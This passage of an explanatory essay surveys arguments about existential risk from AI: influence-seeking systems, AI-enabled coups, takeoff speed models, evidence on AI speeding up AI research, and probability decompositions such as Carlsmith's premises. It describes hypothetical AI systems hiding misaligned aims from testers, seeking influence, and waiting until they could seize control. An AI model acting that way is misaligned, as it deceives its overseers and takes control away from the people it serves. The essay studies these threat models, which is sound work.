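In the second failure, some AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well to gain people's trust, so rewarding systems that seem helpful would not get rid of it. Christiano does not know how often such systems would appear. Many different goals would give an AI a reason to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them. He finds it very plausible that developers would create influence-seeking systems if they made no special effort to avoid it.

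Such systems would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. That could change once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few might stop behaving as intended, which would make the crisis worse and lead others to do the same. Even without a visible disaster, military leaders could give an order, find that their automated forces ignored it, and discover that every means of responding had the same fault.

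Unlike Karnofsky's argument, Christiano's does not have to assume that AI systems would join forces. It requires only that they face the same change in incentives at the same time. But they would have to hide their aims from everyone who tested them, including other AI systems, which makes the second failure the most demanding of the five versions. Christiano expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, such as an automated company that runs off with its customers' money. He fears that people might become so good at fixing these that none before the final one would be alarming enough to prompt a serious response. He thinks faster progress would make both failures worse, but he is worried even if people have several years to react.

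### A small group that uses AI to seize power

A person who wants to rule a country by force needs thousands of others to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Obedient AI systems would do neither, so if they could fight, watch the population and run the administration, whoever controlled them could rule without most of that cooperation. A 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is about the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power in this way.

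In this scenario, people supply the plan and the ambition, so the AI does not have to be misaligned. Progress on alignment could even increase the danger if it only made AI reliably obey whoever controlled it, because a reliable system would be more useful to a plotter. The AI would need to replace soldiers and officials well enough to keep control of a country, which would be demanding for present systems but much easier than outwitting all of humanity.

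Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, explain why the result could be catastrophic even if the group meant well. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might agree about many policies today, yet each might use unlimited power to create a world that the others would regard as a terrible loss. Grace and Young also give two counterarguments. The first is that people's values might be quite similar if they thought about them for long enough, though someone who has just seized power may not take the time. The second is that anything that gives people more power carries the same danger, so AI is not special. This is partly true, since rifles and radios have also helped dictators, but those dictators still needed soldiers willing to fire the rifles, and AI might remove that need.

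Such a coup would leave some people, rather than machines, in control. It would still be an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevented nearly everyone else from shaping the future. Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers changed sides, when the ruler died without an accepted successor, or when another country invaded. Obedient AI would deal with the first threat and might help with the others. To make its rule permanent, the group would also have to settle who inherited control of the AI and stay safe from every rival state with its own AI. That comes close to requiring a decisive strategic advantage.

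## Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Only some versions of the case for existential risk from AI need a fast takeoff. In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, a laboratory builds a system about as capable as its own researchers, the system improves itself, and within weeks nobody can control it. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could take decades. Several critics have argued that the danger largely disappears if AI cannot improve itself explosively.

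Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), Bostrom instead calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and he thinks that one or the other is highly likely. A two-year takeoff would therefore fit Bostrom's prediction, even though many people would call it slow.

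### Speed, continuity and the number of leaders

Speed is easy to confuse with continuity, meaning whether capability grows in small steps or in jumps. A system that improved by 1% every hour would never make a sudden jump, but after a month it would be more than a thousand times as capable. Progress could also be slow and discontinuous, if one discovery produced a large jump between years of stagnation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, report that the AI researcher Rohin Shah thinks of a slow takeoff as a gradual one, rather than one that takes a long time. In that sense, a "slow" takeoff could be over in a year.

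A fast takeoff makes a single leading project more likely, for reasons that depend on how much advantage a lead gives, but it doesn't guarantee one. If several companies used the same published method, they might all go through a fast takeoff in the same month. A single leader is also possible without a fast takeoff, since a government that controlled the supply of advanced chips might remain the only leader during a slow one.

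### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I.J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't establish this. Even if each machine designs a better successor, each improvement could be smaller than the last or take longer to find.

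In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build something at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without having his talent for design.

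Bostrom's version allows for improvements that get harder to find. He proposes a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant while the system's own effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Bostrom gets faster growth than this by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

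Suppose that human engineers, working at a constant rate, would double a system's intelligence every 18 months. The system then starts to contribute as much effort as they do, and its contribution grows with its intelligence. According to Thorstad, its intelligence would double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and become infinite at 18 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula would stop applying before then. The dispute is over whether it would ever apply, and how far intelligence would have risen by the time it stopped applying.

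### A model of successive doublings

A simpler model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's capability takes four months, and each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024.

| f | First five doublings | All ten doublings | The tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 months | 18 months | 16 days |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months | 4 months |
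| 1.2 | 30 months | 104 months | 21 months |

The model produces an explosion only if f is below 1. At f = 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many occur within 20 months. At f = 1.2, the tenth doubling alone takes nearly two years. But the paths start out much alike, with the first two doublings taking 7.2 months at f = 0.8, 8 months at f = 1 and 8.8 months at f = 1.2. Because measurements of AI capability are rough, observers might have trouble telling which path they were on until an explosion was well under way.

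An intelligence explosion is also different from a fast takeoff. If the first doubling took a week and each later one took 1.1 times as long as the one before (f = 1.1), progress would be slowing down the whole time, but ten doublings would still take less than four months. If the first doubling took four years and f were 0.95, there would be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but the first ten doublings would take 32 years. Disproving the intelligence explosion therefore doesn't show that takeoff will be slow.

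In the model, faster growth also turns the same lead in time over a rival into a larger lead in capability. If capability doubles every d months, a project with a six-month lead is 2^(6/d) times as capable as its nearest competitor. That is 1.4 times at a doubling time of 12 months, 2.8 times at four months and 64 times at one month.

When doublings keep getting shorter, a fixed head start produces a widening gap in capability. Suppose two companies follow the path with f = 0.8, and one starts six months after the other. When the second company starts, the first is about three times as capable. A year later, the leader has completed ten doublings and the follower only four, so the leader is about 64 times as capable. At f = 1.2, the same head start leaves the leader only 1.2 times as capable by its tenth doubling. These figures assume that the follower can't copy the leader's methods or hire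 its staff, which would narrow the gap. They also don't show what a company could do if it were 64 times as capable as its rival.

### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human-level intelligence. He denies that its growth would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and he warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising steeply. A famous model published in 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but Thorstad cites more recent projections that it will level off at about 11 billion.

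He expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. In the 1950s, pharmaceutical companies obtained more than 40 new American drug approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s they obtained fewer than one. The chip industry kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, by spending far more money and employing far more people. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on chips fell by a factor of eighteen. This undermines Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance, because Bostrom appealed to Moore's law and assumed that the effort behind it had been roughly constant.

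But chips went on improving exponentially for decades despite the fall in productivity, because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. If AI systems can do research, effort could grow without anyone having to train more scientists. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one loop, progress in some fields of research helps others. In the other, a richer economy pays for more research. A simple simulation in the paper, based on trends in AI, produces a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out a fast takeoff, but the simulation's result depends on the assumption that AI can take over all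 software research.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a computer program could do nine-tenths of its work instantly and the remaining tenth no faster than before, it would run only ten times as fast overall. Some parts of AI research may be hard to speed up, such as building power stations and chip factories. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article that appeared in the Hindustan Times, adds the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized. But it also notes that designing algorithms seemed safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it. A tenfold limit would rule out the kind of explosion Good imagined, but would still allow a decade of progress in a year.

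The laws of physics and shortages of energy, money and materials must eventually stop any kind of growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But nobody has shown that these limits lie close to human intelligence, and a limit far above it would not protect anyone.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. This is good evidence that faster chips alone will not cause an intelligence explosion. But whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. A steady rise in Elo rating,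 for example, is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, which may matter more in a contest for power.

Thorstad concludes that without an intelligence explosion, the argument he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky loses its original reason for treating misaligned AI as an existential threat. He applies this conclusion only to fears that rest on that argument. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if there were enough copies of it. If he is right, such a small advance may be enough to create that threat.

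### Benthall's argument from prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works directly with Bostrom's formula. He observes that Bostrom doesn't consider what happens if recalcitrance rises with intelligence. Suppose both the system's effort and its recalcitrance rise in a straight line as it becomes more intelligent:

dI/dt = (aI + b) ÷ (cI + d)

Here, I is intelligence, dI/dt is its rate of change, and a, b, c and d are positive constants. When I is large, b and d hardly matter and the rate approaches a ÷ c. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the previous one. In the model of successive doublings, f would approach 2.

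To find out whether recalcitrance really would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He describes an agent that starts with some beliefs about the world and revises them as it gets evidence. It could improve its predictions in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
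- It could start from better beliefs, but without evidence it has no way of knowing which beliefs are better.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to observe or interact with the world.

Benthall infers that an AI could not become vastly better at prediction just by rewriting its own software. It would need more hardware and data, and these might become harder to acquire as it used up the easiest sources.

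This is a strong objection to a program becoming superintelligent on a single isolated computer. It is much weaker when applied to an AI company, which regularly buys chips and data and can buy more if its products sell well. Benthall also doesn't estimate how far present systems are from the limits he identifies. He says that his argument is not decisive, and that without a model of the environment, nobody can know how hard it is to collect data. His advice to shift attention from catastrophic AI to policy on data access and storage assumes that catastrophe requires an intelligence explosion.

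### Whether AI research has begun to sustain itself

Since these papers appeared, AI has begun to do substantial AI research, so the argument no longer has to rely only on analogies with drugs and transistors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

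Their condition depends on the product of three quantities:

1. How much more efficient algorithms become when research effort increases. Efficiency and effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues take the ratio to be 1.
2. How much capability improves when algorithms become more efficient. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. How much more effective research becomes when AI gains a point.

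With these values, progress sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. A 15% gain in productivity eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models 16 points apart, one released in February 2025 and the other in 2026. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop had roughly three-fifths of the strength it would need. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the period would understate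 its latest value. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, add in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The choice of productivity figure could explain much of the difference between the two estimates. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that range replaced Anthropic's fourfold figure, the loop would fall short by a factor of about 3.5 to 7. All of these numbers come from people estimating their own productivity, which they don't do very well. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff provided little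 evidence about the overall risk.

Other measurements are less subjective. Anthropic says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one test, and that they had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. But the test did not require them to think of experiments worth doing, which is harder than repeating existing ones.

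In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of AI development. METR published newer evidence on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

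The change since September partly reflects the inclusion of unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it added newer models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The index rewards success at tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other kinds of work. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

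Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

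METR's figure weakens one of Naam's arguments, that progress had not yet begun to accelerate, but it does not show that an explosion has started. A company that doubles its pace once has gone through a period with f below 1, but an explosion requires the doublings to keep getting shorter. Anthropic was also adding staff and computers throughout, and Cunningham and colleagues' condition concerns what would happen without those additions. METR found that AI mostly assisted human researchers, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

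AI may not even have started the speed-up. Epoch AI found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. A new training method could explain such a change even if AI did nothing to speed up research, and METR itself thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

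Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI at only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and improve much more slowly at politics or medicine. AI might also speed up only part of AI research. If two necessary processes each account for half of the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them almost free, the cost halves and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

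Reed (2026) says in *The Goodhart Singularity* that general superintelligence arriving soon after the automation of AI research is almost the default story of AI progress. There is good reason to doubt that story, because progress might accelerate only in narrow areas such as programming. But a narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, since hacking and weapons design may have more in common with programming than with politics.

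Experts take an intelligence explosion seriously but don't regard it as certain. In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to one, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). An expert could agree with that and still think an explosion unlikely. Also in 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computation, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records.

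### Which versions depend on speed

A surprise takeover is the scenario that depends most on speed. In Yudkowsky's story about the simulated universe, the attackers need only three days of their victims' time, and nobody has a chance to notice. If AI took ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, governments and companies would see many intermediate systems, some of which would probably misbehave. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* relies on developers quickly scaling up an AI until it can kill everyone, so a slow takeoff would undermine one of its main steps.

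The idea that one project will outrun everyone else also depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. If capabilities double every month, a company needs a six-month lead to be 64 times as capable as its rivals. If they double every year, it needs a six-year lead, and few companies could keep their methods secret for that long. But a takeoff can be slow for years and accelerate near the end, in which case a modest lead could turn into a large one.

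A decisive strategic advantage may not require a factor of 64. The conquistadors Kokotajlo describes won without overwhelming strength, partly by exploiting divisions among their opponents. An AI that could do the same might sometimes need only the 2.8-fold advantage from a six-month lead with four-month doublings.

A leader could also increase its advantage by keeping its best systems to itself. METR found that Anthropic had not released three models it finished training between July and October 2026. Rivals who judged the company by its public products would have underestimated it. But they may have had unreleased models too, so this alone does not show who was ahead.

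In Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems, AI can gain the advantage after a slow takeoff even if no single project does, because much of its strength comes from positions people have given it. This scenario requires widespread hidden misalignment, but no sudden improvement in any system.

Yudkowsky's claim that humanity must succeed on the first try partly holds even if takeoff is slow. However gradually AI improves, there will be a first time that some system, or group of systems, could take control and keep it. Engineers can't practise on that situation, because nobody could try again after a failure. Speed does affect how unfamiliar the situation will be. Most of what people learn from studying a system for a year should still apply if the dangerous system is only slightly more capable, but much of it may not if the dangerous system is a thousand times more capable. Even with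 gradual progress, though, a misaligned system would still have a reason to behave well until it could take control.

Other versions of the argument depend little or not at all on speed. Cappelen and colleagues allow thousands of years. Kulveit and colleagues need AI to replace people in nearly all important work, which could take decades. A small group using obedient AI to seize power could wait until AI had replaced enough soldiers and officials. In Karnofsky's version, the computers that trained the first human-level system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it, even if no later system were more capable.

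The economist Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the steady progress already under way. He points out that in about three years, AI went from being unreliable at adding four-digit numbers to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. At that rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. This is a fair criticism of a debate that treats an explosion as the only thing to fear. But he also says that alignment research might keep up with steady progress and would immediately fall behind in an explosion, which would make an explosion significantly more dangerous.

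### What a slow takeoff offers

The most obvious benefit of a slow takeoff is time. With f = 1.2, the ten doublings in the model take almost nine years instead of a year and a half. Researchers could use those years to test alignment methods on real systems, and legislatures could pass laws and then correct them. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if capabilities accelerate, regulators, courts and democratic procedures will lag behind and have less time to put safeguards in place. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy caution that even a takeoff of ten or twenty years would be short in practice, because adequate safety measures may take longer than that to develop. Nobody knows how long they will take, so it is unclear whether nine years would be enough.

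Slow progress also gives more warning. Shah expects AI systems to fail in less serious ways before they fail in ways that cause extinction, and he thinks people will learn from the earlier failures rather than just patch them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how a system might fail in the future. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports both sides, because OpenAI did contain its agents, but only after missing earlier warnings. A slow takeoff would give people more chances to respond to such warnings, but they could still miss them.

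A slow takeoff would make it harder for a misaligned AI to choose between acting early and waiting. If its abilities doubled every week, it could wait a month and act with far better odds of success. If they doubled every two years, waiting would mean hiding its aims through years of testing, and its developer might replace it with a system that had different goals. Acting early would be more likely to fail, and a failed attempt would be the clearest warning people could get.

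Finally, a slow takeoff makes it more likely that several projects will remain close in strength. A system that tried to seize control would then face others nearly as capable, whose owners would have good reason to stop it. This protection fails if the systems cooperate with each other against people, as Karnofsky worries they might. Close rivalry also leaves companies less free to delay a product for safety, and it drives gradual disempowerment.

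## How the probability of very capable AI enters the argument

A slow takeoff would give people more time to respond, but there will be no takeoff of any speed unless someone builds very capable AI. The risk of catastrophe from such AI is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds very capable AI) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) divides the risk from superintelligence into the chance that someone builds it and the chance of catastrophe if they do. If the first is 40% and the second is 10%, the risk is 4%. Swapping the two numbers gives the same result, so two people can agree on the total risk while disagreeing about both of its parts.

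The case for existential risk from AI does not need very capable AI to be certain, or even likely. Someone who halves their estimate of the probability that such AI will be built also halves their estimate of the risk. To make the risk negligible by lowering that probability alone, they would have to be almost sure that nobody will ever build such AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith splits the risk into more parts. His argument, published in April 2021, concerns the systems he defines by their advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. He lists six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting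 the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
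| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Estimate for all six together | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities to get his total: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%.

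The first two premises are the closest to the claim that someone will build very capable AI. Carlsmith gives them a combined probability of 52%, and gives the other four about 10% if the first two are true. Being certain that such AI was coming would therefore slightly less than double his original estimate. The superforecasters' figures for the first two premises multiply to 72%, so they were more confident than he was that such AI would come. They still thought a catastrophe much less likely, mainly because they disagreed with him about what would happen afterwards.

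On the third premise, Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, but he thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. A system could pass by pretending to be aligned, but it would need particular motives and would have to avoid detection. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to alarm people before the fourth premise comes true. Six hurricanes like Katrina would cause roughly a trillion dollars of damage, so damage on that scale would still leave humanity far from losing control of everything.

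His total covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI that seeks power. It leaves out, for example, a small group using obedient AI to take over a country, and most forms of gradual disempowerment. Anyone who takes those dangers seriously would put the total risk higher.

### A deadline or thousands of years

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. He says that the main arguments do not depend on the date and that a later one would raise his probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and a much higher probability would be reasonable over that period.

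Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone builds very capable AI for the first time. The chance that it happens within 50 years is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Within 2,000 years it is about 86%. A person could therefore strongly doubt that very capable AI will be built this century and still expect it eventually. But the chance accumulates like this only if people might overcome the obstacles in any given year, which they could not do if a law of nature made such AI impossible.

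The arrival date can also affect the second probability. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. On those figures, one that arrived in 2042 would carry a 30% risk. He calls his estimates very uncertain, and the steady yearly improvement is an assumption. But they illustrate how a delay could reduce the risk even if superintelligence were certain to arrive eventually. During the delay, however, humanity would face other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove.

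### Putting numbers on the survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues use their four survival stories to calculate the existential risk from AI. They compare the method to tossing four coins in turn, each with its own bias, where humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They illustrate the method with several imaginary people, who give each story the following chances of success if the earlier ones have failed.

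| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does. Because the calculation multiplies the four stories' probabilities of failure, the two estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to survival, which the optimist considers only about three times as likely as the pessimist does.

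"AI Survival Stories" rejects the strong optimist's position because of the difficulties each survival story faces, and concludes that the risk is at least 5%. It supports this with a calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a plateau, in which scientific barriers or a ban prevent very capable AI from ever appearing, and a 20% chance that such AI does appear. To keep the overall risk under 5%, humanity's chance of surviving it must then be more than 75%, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The same calculation gives the required chance of survival for other estimates of how likely a plateau is.

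| Chance that very capable AI is ever built | Chance of survival needed to keep the risk to 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

A sceptic who gives very capable AI only a 5% chance can meet this limit without expecting alignment or oversight to work. Everyone else must combine their doubt about such AI with some confidence that people could survive it. Whether a 75% chance of survival is too optimistic depends on how serious the difficulties with alignment and oversight are, and the imaginary people's numbers are not evidence about that.

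### A ban and a doubt with the same result

The alignment fan's estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Suppose that governments begin to cooperate, and the chance of a successful ban rises from 20% to 60%. The chance that a ban fails drops from 80% to 40%, which halves the risk:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 10.8%

Now suppose that governments do nothing, but the alignment fan reads a persuasive article about the limits of present AI methods. She raises her credence in a technical plateau from 10% to 55%, and her estimate also halves:

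0.45 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 10.8%

In the first case, governments have lowered the chance of a catastrophe. In the second, only the alignment fan's estimate of that chance has fallen, like that of the driver who heard her brakes would probably last.

Her new doubt still makes a ban seem less useful to her. Before she read the article, raising the ban's chance of success from 20% to 60% would have lowered her estimate of the risk by 10.8 percentage points. Now it would lower it by only 5.4, because she thinks nature may already prevent what the ban is meant to prevent. This is a sensible reason to spend less on a ban if the article is right, but if it is wrong, she will neglect a precaution that people need.

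A single figure for the risk can also depend on a guess about what people will do. The alignment fan's original 21.6% includes a 20% chance of a successful ban. Her estimate would be 27% if she knew there would be no ban, and zero if she knew a ban would hold. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that when people are choosing a strategy, the probability of doom under that strategy may be more relevant than the overall probability. McAleese makes a similar point about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 10% risk from unaligned AI this century. That estimate assumes humanity will make a significant effort to reduce the danger, so it isn't evidence that no effort is necessary.

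### Whether long chains understate the risk

Several of Carlsmith's critics think AI is more dangerous than he does. They object to his method because they think multiplying a long list of probabilities tends to produce a misleadingly small number.

*Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages, with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed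 four stages would still have at most a 50% chance at each remaining one. According to Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he was probably imagining the later stages without first updating his beliefs about Trump.

The same error could affect estimates of AI risk. If misaligned AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, people have evidently failed to control it, and a forecaster should account for that when estimating what comes next. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and two others. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. Six premises at 99% each give a total of 94%, while six at 90% give 53%. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false, for example if someone without a strong incentive builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. His total is therefore a lower bound, and he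 would add a percentage point or two to it.

The survival-story calculation has a similar weakness. A moderate optimist who thought of a fifth story, and gave it the same 50% chance as the others, would lower the estimated risk from 6.25% to about 3.1% even though nothing in the world had changed. The fifth story would justify the lower figure only if it gave humanity another way to survive when the first four had failed.

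In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies his own probabilities to a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument. He gives 85% to the premise that dangerous systems become feasible by 2070, 95% to the premise that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are attractive to deploy, and 95% to the premise that the misaligned ones then cause an existential catastrophe. His result is 77%, while Carlsmith's probabilities for the same premises, 65%, 35% and 20%, give about 5%. The number of premises therefore cannot explain their disagreement. Soares expects high-quality thinking to be enough to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps through nanomachines. He would be much more hopeful if AGI arrived after 2070.

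This shorter version gives only weak support to Carlsmith's total, because he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to make the versions agree. He gives a better defence in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Almost any catastrophe of the kind he describes would involve the last three premises, and the first is fairly undemanding, so the scenarios he might be missing are mostly ones where the second or third premise is false. He doubts that these account for more than about half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his total. He adds that a forecaster who skips the steps and guesses the answer may not notice how many things have to happen.

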